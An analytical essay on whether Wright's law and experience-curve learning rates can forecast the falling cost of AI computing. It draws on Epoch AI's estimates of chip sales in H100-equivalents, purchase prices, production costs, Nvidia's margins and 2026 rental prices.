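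Their own estimate of 20% comes from quarterly, firm-level data on DRAM, the most common type of computer memory, within individual generations of chips. They also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although some observers had attributed Japan's success in memory chips to faster learning. Knowledge spread as much between firms in different countries as between firms in the same country.

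This last finding supports the use of a worldwide production total, even though a firm learns about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a competitor's. Suppose a firm has made 10 of every 100 chips in the world. If each of its own chips counts as one unit of experience and each competitor's chip as a third, the firm has 10 units from its own production and 30 from everyone else's, so three-quarters of its useful experience comes from other firms. But Goldberg and colleagues, whose estimate for chip foundries is about 22%, warn that knowledge crosses borders because firms choose to share it, and they could choose to stop.

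A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once. It also found that firms learn faster early in a product's life. Both results suggest that 20% could be too high for a chip that has been in production for some time.

Learning rates are much higher in records that combine many generations. The table below uses the estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* for the seven products whose cumulative production grew by more than a third each year.

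| Product | Years of data | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser diodes | 12 | 128% | 25% | 17% |
| DRAM | 37 | 89% | 36% | 38% |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 84% | 45% | 47% |
| Transistors | 38 | 79% | 39% | 44% |
| Polypropylene | 9 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| Solar modules | 41 | 37% | 11% | 23% |

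The 38% for DRAM is almost twice the 20% average that Irwin and Klenow found within single generations of chips. Much of the difference probably comes from new generations, which store more data for the money, a gain that the within-generation average leaves out. The transistor record also includes gains from better chips, because it counts individual transistors and so grows when engineers fit more on each chip as well as when factories make more chips. A count of H100-equivalents grows in the same two ways, so the long hardware records are a better guide for it than the 20% for physical memory chips.

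But those long records may reflect the passage of time more than experience. Time trends have worked well for forecasting transistors. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors in computer processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual figures fell within their predicted ranges. However, the test covered only a short period, and it concerned the number of transistors rather than their cost.

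One commenter in an online forum discussion of the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress from December 2025, also made an informal comparison by plotting semiconductor progress against several measures. Up to 2010, calendar years fitted slightly better than cumulative investment, and delaying the investment figures by three years made no important difference. The commenter expected investment to fit better after 2010, but only because companies had invested less in response to slower progress. This is very weak evidence, because the plot was a rough one made with the help of an AI model, and it measured investment rather than production.

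### A starting range for AI chips

These tests support a starting range of about 15% to 45% for the learning rate of AI computing, measured per doubling of H100-equivalents. The lower end is close to the rates for laser diodes and for wartime labor when a time trend is included, and the upper end is close to the rate for transistors. Solar modules, at 20% to 23%, and Wright's original 20% are in the lower half. With sevenfold growth in two years, the range implies that costs will fall by 37% to 81%. This is too wide for most practical purposes, so the range is mainly useful as a check on estimates from AI chip data.

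Estimates near the upper end also need some caution, because AI chip production is growing much faster than transistor production did. The 44% fall in transistor costs per doubling might carry over to AI chips if progress depends on experience, but if it depends on time, the 39% yearly fall would carry over instead. Cumulative AI capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 1.4 doublings, so a 39% yearly fall would appear as a learning rate of only 30%. The same calculation gives 28% for DRAM and 35% for hard disk drives.

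A forecast that assumes a change in growth needs one more adjustment, because in the wartime study experience explained only about half of the fall in cost. If the learning rate is 20% and growth in the cumulative total slows from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 8% a year and the time-trend model predicts 27%. An equal split between experience and time gives 18%. For AI chips the equal split is a guess, but it is a more reasonable default than attributing the whole fall to either experience or time.

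## Sales records: how much AI computing capacity exists

Applying Wright's law requires a figure for cumulative production, which chip companies rarely publish for AI chips. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold, and Google does not disclose its volumes at all. The growth rates in the basic calculation therefore come from estimates, and all the main ones are Epoch AI's. Its rates for different periods imply that capacity would grow between fivefold and elevenfold in two years, with the most recent rate implying about sevenfold growth.

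### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports for computing products in data centers, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, and divides each type's revenue by an estimated average price. For the first quarter of 2025, this gives about 521,000 B200s, the main Blackwell chip at the time, at roughly $37,000 each. One B200 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit performance, so these chips count as 1.3 million H100e.

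Most inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each a range, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for the price of a B200. A program draws a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips and repeats the process many times. The median result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results becomes the interval. For the B200s above, the interval runs from 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e. Most intervals for other chips are wider, with the upper end about twice the lower end.

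This method links any error in the count to an error in the price. If Epoch AI has overestimated the price of recent chips, it has also underestimated how many Nvidia sold. An analyst who fits Wright's law to both series would then underestimate both the growth in capacity and the fall in cost.

One set of figures from Nvidia allows a direct check of these estimates. Chief executive Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell. If Huang's round numbers were exact, the worldwide total would be about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5%, higher than estimated. That is close for an estimate based on revenue and press reports about prices. The shortfall is in the newest chips, so correcting it would slightly raise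 the growth rate.

The evidence for other designers is less direct:

- For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips and subtracts what other customers spent, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for 2024. It estimates the price by adding up the cost of a chip's parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin, around 60% of the price. A TPUv7 that costs about $5,000 to make comes out at about $12,000.
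- Amazon said in February 2026 that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI uses that number.
- AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, combines its AI chips with other data center products in its accounts. It did disclose that the AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.
- For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI combines the estimates of outside analysts.

Past revisions give a better idea of the likely errors than the intervals do. Before Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated Trainium2 sales at about 2.5 million chips, based on the size of Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the cut to 1.4 million in March 2026, which removed about 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the worldwide total. In January 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36%, but the number of TPUs by only 5%, after experts advised that Google moved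 to new generations faster than the model assumed. An estimate of a company's capacity in H100-equivalents can therefore be badly wrong even when the number of chips is nearly right.

### The total so far

Epoch AI launched its database with a total of more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The January estimates for Nvidia stopped in late October 2025, so they missed most of the year's last quarter, which alone probably added about four million. The difference of roughly five million is therefore not a measure of sales between January and May.

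More than half of the 20 million H100e were sold in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table adds up to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, more than all recorded sales through the end of 2023. If the total grows 2.6-fold during 2026, the rate Epoch AI reported in November, it will reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

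### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI's growth estimates differ in which companies and years they cover and in whether they measure the accumulated total or the amount added.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Quarterly sales, all major designers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) | 10.9-fold (7.3 to 16.8) |
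| Total sold, all major designers | 2025 | About 3-fold | About 9-fold |
| Quarterly additions | 2023 | About 6-fold | Lasted only one year |
| Quarterly additions | 2024 to mid-2026 | About 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 8-bit computing capacity | One year, published November 2026 | 2.6-fold | 6.8-fold |

Sevenfold growth in two years is 2.65-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the two most recent estimates and slightly below the bottom of the interval for the record since 2022. It is a reasonable figure for the current pace, but it is too low for the period from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, when the recorded total grew about 13-fold.

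The 2.3-fold estimate is the least useful of the six for a forecast made now, because it covers only Nvidia and ends before most Blackwell sales. But it is the only one that seems to measure installed capacity in the strict sense. In Epoch AI's table for that series, the capacity of Nvidia's Volta chips, which first appear in 2017, falls by about a quarter between 2022 and late 2023, as it would if owners were retiring them.

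The 3.3-fold estimate is a trend in the amount sold each quarter, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in total capacity. The difference would not matter if growth were steady, but sales surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A single trend line for 2022 to 2025 averages that surge with the slower growth that followed, so it overstates growth over the next two years unless there is a similar surge.

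Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

In May, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow twofold to threefold during 2026. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives 2.2-fold growth in the capacity that companies buy. But a forecast made this way already assumes how fast computing gets cheaper, so using it in Wright's law to predict the fall in cost would be partly circular.

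Spending is also the most obvious limit on growth. Epoch AI noted in the same article that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year and took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. It added that rapid growth in spending was not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

### Stock and additions

Total installed computing capacity keeps growing quickly for some time after sales slow down. Each year it grows by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of that year's additions to the total at the start of the year. After a surge in sales, the starting total is still small compared with the new additions, so this ratio stays high.

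Suppose the computing capacity added in four successive years is 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units. The yearly additions grow sixfold in the second year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, much like AI chip sales since 2022.

| Year | Additions | Growth in additions | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |

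In the fourth year the total is still growing faster than additions, and the difference would take several more years to disappear. Growth in the actual total has also slowed, from about 4.4-fold in 2024 to threefold in 2025, and the November 2026 estimate is 2.6-fold. The total would have slowed in much the same way if additions had grown at a constant 2.5-fold a year since the start of 2024, so these three figures alone don't show that chip sales were losing momentum.

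Another sevenfold increase would take the total from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 140 million by the end of 2027. The industry added about 13 million in 2025, so it would need to add about 34 million in 2026 and 86 million in 2027. A forecast of sevenfold growth therefore assumes that additions keep growing by slightly more than 2.5-fold a year, which is about their rate since 2024.

If sales instead stayed at the 2025 level, the total would reach 46 million by the end of 2027. That is 2.3-fold growth, or 1.2 doublings rather than 2.8, so Wright's law would predict a much smaller fall in cost.

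### Errors in the count

A constant percentage error cancels in the ratio of two totals, so only errors that change over time affect the growth estimate. If the first total were 10% too high and the second 10% too low, true growth of 8.6-fold would appear as sevenfold, a difference of only 0.3 doublings.

The sales totals sometimes include chips that Nvidia has sold to server makers but cloud companies have not yet received. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed an installation time of about three months in May 2025, which had fallen to "within weeks" by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. The delay between sale and use affects the growth rate of running capacity only if its length changes. If the delay across the industry had fallen from two quarters to one during 2025, running capacity would have grown 4.4-fold, from 3.6 million to 16 million H100e, while the amount sold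 only tripled. Wright's law depends on production, so an analyst should not use the 4.4-fold figure.

**Retirements.** Ignoring retired chips causes very little error, even in estimates of installed capacity. The total grows 2.6-fold a year, so chips over four years old make up only about 2% of it. IFP, an American think tank, finds that past generations of chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years, and they can do less demanding work for longer. If chips lasted only three years, the retired share would still be 6%.

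Epoch AI believes that the chip designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. If the missing share rose from 5% to 10% over two years, measured growth of sevenfold would correspond to true growth of 7.4-fold, so this gap could hardly change the result.

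**Chinese chips.** Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI prefers the higher figure because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail, and converts it to 530,000 H100e. The conversion rests partly on an assumption about Huawei's newer chip. Huawei has not published its 8-bit speed, so Epoch assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips, which come to only 29,000 H100e. Together, the two companies made up about 4% of the capacity sold worldwide in 2025, so even if their real output was twice as high, the worldwide figure would rise by only 4%.

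The sales record starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for everyone else. The missing early sales are the most serious problem for estimating a learning rate, because a small change in a small starting total has a large effect on growth. In the older Nvidia series, chips from before 2022 made up about 39% of the computing power in place at the end of 2022. Adding roughly 0.2 to 0.3 million H100e for these chips would lower growth between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 from 13-fold to about 11-fold.

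Epoch AI's two series also differ in the early years that both cover. The A100s that Nvidia added in 2022 equal about 17% of all the Hopper capacity in place at the end of 2024 in the older series, but only about 6% in the newer one. The newer series therefore starts from a much lower level, which explains part of the difference between 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth.

The late arrival of AMD, Amazon and Huawei in the record also affects the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because the three accounted for less than 10% of total production as of early 2024, but the estimate is a trend in quarterly sales, and they made up a quarter of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. A fit to the complete quarters in the table, up to the third of 2025, gives 3.9-fold growth a year for all designers and 3.5-fold for Nvidia and Google alone. Including the last quarter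 of 2025, for which the table has only partial data, lowers the first figure to 3.4-fold. All of these are within the published interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which summarizes the evidence better than the central estimate of 3.3.

A count of data centers could eventually provide an independent check. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. Inferring a company's total capacity from its largest sites is uncertain, as the mistake over Trainium2 shows, but the capacity at those sites sets a minimum for the total.

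### Capacity for agentic work

All the estimates so far measure peak 8-bit operations per second, but many AI tasks run far below that peak. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the record of the conversation from memory. The fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with faster memory produces text faster even if its peak speed is the same. Large models also run on several chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly.

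Conversions to H100-equivalents are therefore most accurate for training, which is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic. To compare hardware for running models, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Combining the index with its sales data, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

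The chips added during that year must have been much better suited to agentic work than the older ones. The industry added 1.6 times the peak capacity it had at the start of the year and 3.6 times the agentic capacity. If few chips were retired, each new H100e provided about 2.25 times as much agentic capacity as an old one.

Much of this improvement probably comes from Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which connect 72 chips so closely that they can work on one model together. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a review of benchmark results, reports that Blackwell performed up to 100 times better than an H100 baseline, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. The 100-fold figure is a best case, and some of the results use 4-bit numbers.

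Software also has a large effect in such tests. One technique lets a model propose several tokens and check them in a single step. In the benchmark, it reduced the cost of running a model on a Blackwell system at a high speed per user from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. The chips were the same, so hardware sales records don't reflect this kind of gain.

The 4.6-fold figure for agentic capacity can't simply be put into the basic calculation, because a learning rate estimated from the price of peak computing doesn't reliably predict the price of agentic capacity. The figure amounts to 2.2 doublings in a year, compared with 1.4 for peak computing, so a learning rate of 20% would give a predicted fall in cost of 39% in one year instead of about a quarter. Forecasting the price of agentic capacity requires a price series in the same unit, and a single year of growth is too little to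 fit a curve to.

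## Price records: what chips cost to buy, make and rent

Wright's law predicts unit cost, but an AI chip has several costs. Its designer pays for parts and assembly, its buyer pays the designer's price, and many users rent it by the hour. From 2023 to 2025, the purchase price of a given amount of computing fell by about a third a year. The cost of components seems to have fallen much more slowly in 2025, and rents rose in 2026 even though capacity was still growing 2.6-fold a year.

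### Purchase prices since 2023

The most useful price record for AI chips is a study that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers 24 types of chip and every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the amount that buyers spent on them:

price-performance = sum of (performance × units) / sum of (price × units)

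Each sum covers all chip types, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip is weighted by its share of the quarter's spending, so an excellent chip that hardly anyone bought has almost no effect on the result.

The table below shows the calculation for five of the quarters. A value of 1 is the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Quarter | Average price-performance | Blackwell's share of spending |
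|---|---|---|
| First of 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Second of 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Fourth of 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Second of 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

In Epoch AI's trend line through all 12 quarters, inflation-adjusted price-performance grows by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The price of a unit of computing therefore fell by about 33% a year, with an interval of 26% to 40%. Without the adjustment for inflation, price-performance grew by 45% a year.

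Average price-performance grew unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025 the switch was mostly over, and the average rose only about 2% from the previous quarter.

A straight trend line describes such a path poorly. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year instead of 49%. The published interval also understates the uncertainty in forecasts, because three years of data contain only one complete change of chip generation. An analyst using only the data up to mid-2024 would have concluded that AI computing was hardly getting cheaper, while one using only the later data would have expected its price to halve every year.

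Most chips in the study have a single price for the whole period. In Epoch AI's data, only the H100 and H200 get cheaper, from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. If Nvidia or AMD cut the price of another chip during its production run, the series would not show it. The series therefore measures the gains from new designs fairly well, but it gives very little evidence of whether a given design gets cheaper as factories make more of it, which is what Wright studied.

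Export rules also affected the average. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, cost about $12,000 and offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In the first quarter of 2025 it accounted for 11% of spending and lowered the average by about 9%. Its sales had almost stopped by the autumn, and that drop explains a small part of the year's improvement.

### How number formats change the rate

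Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Without this adjustment, a designer could appear to double a chip's performance just by using numbers with half as many bits.

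The adjustment does not remove the problem entirely. In the study, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 2.3 times the price-performance of an H100. But in the sales table that Epoch AI uses to count H100-equivalents, the same generation of chip has 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit speed and costs $43,000, so it provides only about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. The difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB300 does about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. A buyer whose models need 8-bit numbers gets no benefit from this, and would get better value from the older GB200, which has the same 8-bit speed and costs $6,000 less.

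Sales totals in H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit operations, so a price series used with them should be too. Recalculating the trend from Epoch AI's sales and prices with only 8-bit operations lowers it from 49% to roughly 44% a year, which means prices fell by about 31% a year instead of 33%. The GB300 alone would lower the trend by more, but the starting point also drops because some of the TPUs on sale in early 2023 were no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

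The distortion is much larger when an analyst switches formats partway through and makes no adjustment. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that the performance of graphics chips improves 25-fold every five years. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticize estimates like this for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which they calculate nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

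Their own estimates compare speeds within the same number format and cover the data center chips Nvidia released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit operations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit operations. It doubled more slowly, every 2.05 to 3.79 years, for the 64-bit operations that many scientific simulations need, because Nvidia gave these operations less priority as AI became its main market.

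Release prices also rose, doubling about every five years. Adjusted for this rise, performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.5 years for 32-bit. Memory capacity and bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, grew by only about 23% a year, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years. That was not much faster than prices, which rose 15% a year, so buyers of Nvidia's chips got far less improvement per dollar in memory than in arithmetic.

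### How the choice of chips changes the rate

Before AI chips had their own market, researchers estimated their progress from graphics chips in general. In 2022, Epoch AI compared the prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a rise of 33% a year. Each model counted once regardless of sales, so a graphics card for video games had the same weight as a chip that filled whole data centers.

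The rate changed when Epoch AI looked at smaller groups of the same chips:

| Chips | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 models | 2.46 years | 33% |
| 26 models that AI researchers had used | 2.07 years | 40% |
| 57 models with the best value in their month of release | 2.95 years | 26% |
| 91 models with 16-bit speeds | 2.30 years | 35% |

The faster rate for AI researchers' chips may not reflect faster technical progress. Epoch AI pointed out that laboratories had more money to spend over time. If they moved from mid-range chips to the best ones, the chips they used would seem to improve faster than chips in general. The difference was also not statistically significant, and Epoch AI settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years for the whole period.

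Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such broad comparisons give too much weight to seldom-used chips. They also object to studies that treat tensor operations separately from ordinary arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step, and AI models spend most of their time on this kind of multiplication. Speed jumped when users moved to the new circuits. Data on ordinary 16-bit arithmetic leave out that jump, and data on tensor operations alone start after it. As a result, some earlier estimates of 16-bit progress are 26 to 37 percentage points a year lower than Del Sozzo and colleagues' own.

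The 49% rate since 2023 is higher than any in the table. It is weighted by spending, which suits AI better, but it covers a short period that includes the whole arrival of Blackwell. A longer comparison provides some evidence that the rate is not a fluke. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is also about 49% a year over the nine years between them. However, both chips were Nvidia's best when they appeared, and part of the gain came from the shorter number formats.

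For a forecast over several years, a range of about 30% to 50% annual growth in performance per dollar covers most of this evidence. This is equivalent to a 23% to 33% annual fall in the price of a given level of performance. The upper end reflects what AI companies have recently bought, and the lower end reflects graphics chips over a longer period, when AI demand influenced their design much less.

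### What a chip costs to make

Purchase prices include the designer's profit, which makes up most of the price of Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the chip's production cost as follows, with the last row covering the rest of the total.

| Part of the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
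| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Processor | $900 |
| Other components and assembly | $500 |

The processor, which does all the calculating, accounts for less than 15% of the total cost. It consists of two pieces of silicon, each about 800 square millimeters. According to Epoch AI, TSMC charges roughly $17,000 per wafer, so a cost of $450 per piece implies about 38 working pieces per wafer. Epoch AI estimates the yield, the share of pieces that work, at 40% to 70%, most likely 60%.

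Packaging joins the two pieces to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that sits beside the processor. If the finished package fails its test, the manufacturer loses both the processor and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, so its estimate of this loss ranges from $420 to $1,700 per chip.

At these costs, if engineers learned to raise the processor's yield from 60% to 90%, its cost would fall by a third, or $300. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% as well would save roughly another $700. Together, these savings are 16% of the production cost but less than 3% of the $37,000 that a B200 sells for. Better yields alone therefore could not have produced the fall in purchase prices since 2023.

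If a B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, its gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) is around 80%. Nvidia's actual margin on Blackwell is probably lower, because it sells most of these chips inside servers and racks with other components that have lower margins. Its company-wide margin has been about 73%. The gross margin also has to pay for research, chip design and software, which the $6,400 production cost leaves out.

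With margins this high, competition could change prices more than manufacturing does. If rivals forced Nvidia to accept a 60% margin on the B200, the price would fall 57%, from $37,000 to $16,000, without any improvement in the chip or the factory. That is about as much as two years of progress at the recent rate, but it could happen only once. An analyst who fitted Wright's law to prices during that fall would find a very high learning rate and wrongly expect it to last.

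### Why Google's chips look so cheap

In Epoch AI's study, Google's TPU v6e has about 5.8 times the price-performance of an H100, and the GB300 has 2.3 times. The TPU v6e has 93% of the H100's 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI values it at about $4,100, less than a sixth of the H100's price.

Much of this difference arises because Epoch AI measures price as what each chip costs its main owner. Cloud companies that buy from Nvidia pay Nvidia's margin. Google designs its own TPUs and pays only the production cost plus Broadcom's margin. Amazon also designed its Trainium2, which has a price-performance of about 4.4 on the same scale. An outside buyer would probably pay considerably more for either company's chips. Google and Broadcom recently began selling TPUs to other companies, but the study ends before those sales.

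Nvidia's chips also look cheap at production cost. A B200 priced at its production cost of $6,400 would have about ten times the price-performance of an H100 at its market price. The comparison between 5.8 and 2.3 therefore shows that Google gets computing more cheaply than Nvidia's customers do, but it doesn't measure how much better Google's engineering is.

The mix of prices also affects the average. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending in late 2025 from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, average price-performance would have risen by about 15%. AI companies would have got more computing for their money, but this gain would have come from avoiding Nvidia's margin and had little to do with experience in making chips.

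### Memory takes a growing share

Production costs have shifted toward memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor stayed at about 13% or 14%. These shares are uncertain by several percentage points, but error in the cost of memory alone would not explain the full rise in memory's share.

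The main reason is that designers put more memory on each chip. The B300, the chip in the GB300, has 288 gigabytes, compared with 192 for the B200 and 80 for the H100. At about $15 per gigabyte, moving from the B200 to the B300 adds more than $1,400 to the production cost but doesn't raise peak 8-bit speed. Similarly, Google's newest chip in the sales table, the TPU v7, is 2.5 times as fast as the v6e but costs Google about three times as much, so it provides slightly less peak computing per dollar.

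This spending makes sense for the companies, because memory limits many AI tasks more than arithmetic does. But a price per H100-equivalent includes the spending and leaves out the performance it adds, so the price of peak computing will tend to fall more slowly than the price of the work users want done.

Supply is also tight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates that Epoch AI collected. Memory then became the new bottleneck. In the second half of 2025 the four designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines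 at SK Hynix, one of only three suppliers.

Processors have been easier to get, since the four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers and could outbid phone makers for more. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a newer process whose wafers cost about $20,000, compared with $17,500 for the current one. This adds little to the total cost because the processor is a small part of it.

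The component totals also allow a rough comparison between production cost and price. Spending on components rose 2.4-fold, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, while the computing capacity sold rose 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold. The component cost per H100-equivalent therefore fell by only about 4% to 12%, while the average purchase price of an H100-equivalent fell by about 40%.

The true fall in component costs was probably somewhat larger, because the 2025 total includes parts for chips that the designers had not yet sold. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the fall in price that year came from the designers, above all Nvidia, earning less on each unit of computing. Nvidia still made a profit of about $30,000 on each B200, more than the price of an H100, while giving buyers much more computing per dollar. Wright's law describes production costs, and purchase prices in 2025 are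 weak evidence of how fast those fell.

### Rents rose in 2026

Many companies rent AI chips from cloud providers instead of buying them. On the price index published by Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, the B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $6.75 on September 7. The H100 reached $3.28, up 22% from $2.69 a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news article. The H100 was by then four years old, an age at which a chip normally loses value.

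Reported rental prices depend heavily on what an index measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two figures for the H100 in mid-October. Customers of specialized AI cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour, according to an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The difference between October's $2.74 and Ornn's $3.28 for September does not show that rents fell, since the two figures may come from different sets of deals.

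Rental terms also differ, from hourly rental to commitments of up to five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces an index for one-year H100 contracts, which the firm builds from surveys of cloud companies and their customers and checks against real transactions. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a combined index of short-term and contract prices. To build it, the firm rejects implausibly large price jumps and carries the last accepted price forward when a source is briefly missing. These rules keep out errors but could also delay the index's response to a real jump in the market.

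Averages over groups of chips are even harder to interpret. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices for 17 models at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The median for the middle group, which includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest group includes Blackwell chips, which had barely reached the market in October 2024, so much of its rise may come from more expensive chips being added to the index. The fall in the oldest group's median shows that scarcity did not raise the rent of every chip.

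### Why scarcity separates rent from cost

In 2026, renting a chip cost several times as much per hour as owning one. In July, SemiAnalysis put the cost of ownership for the largest cloud companies at $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $1.22 for an H200 on its benchmark page, *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*. The table compares these costs with Ornn's September rents and also gives the rent per H100-equivalent.

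| Chip | Rent per hour | Owner's cost per hour | Rent divided by cost | Rent per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | | | $3.28 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $1.22 | 3.7 | $4.56 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $1.73 | 3.9 | $2.67 |

Smaller cloud companies pay more for hardware and loans than hyperscalers do, and every owner's chips go unrented for some hours, so these ratios overstate profit. But a B200 rented out for every hour of the year would bring in $59,000, well above its purchase price.

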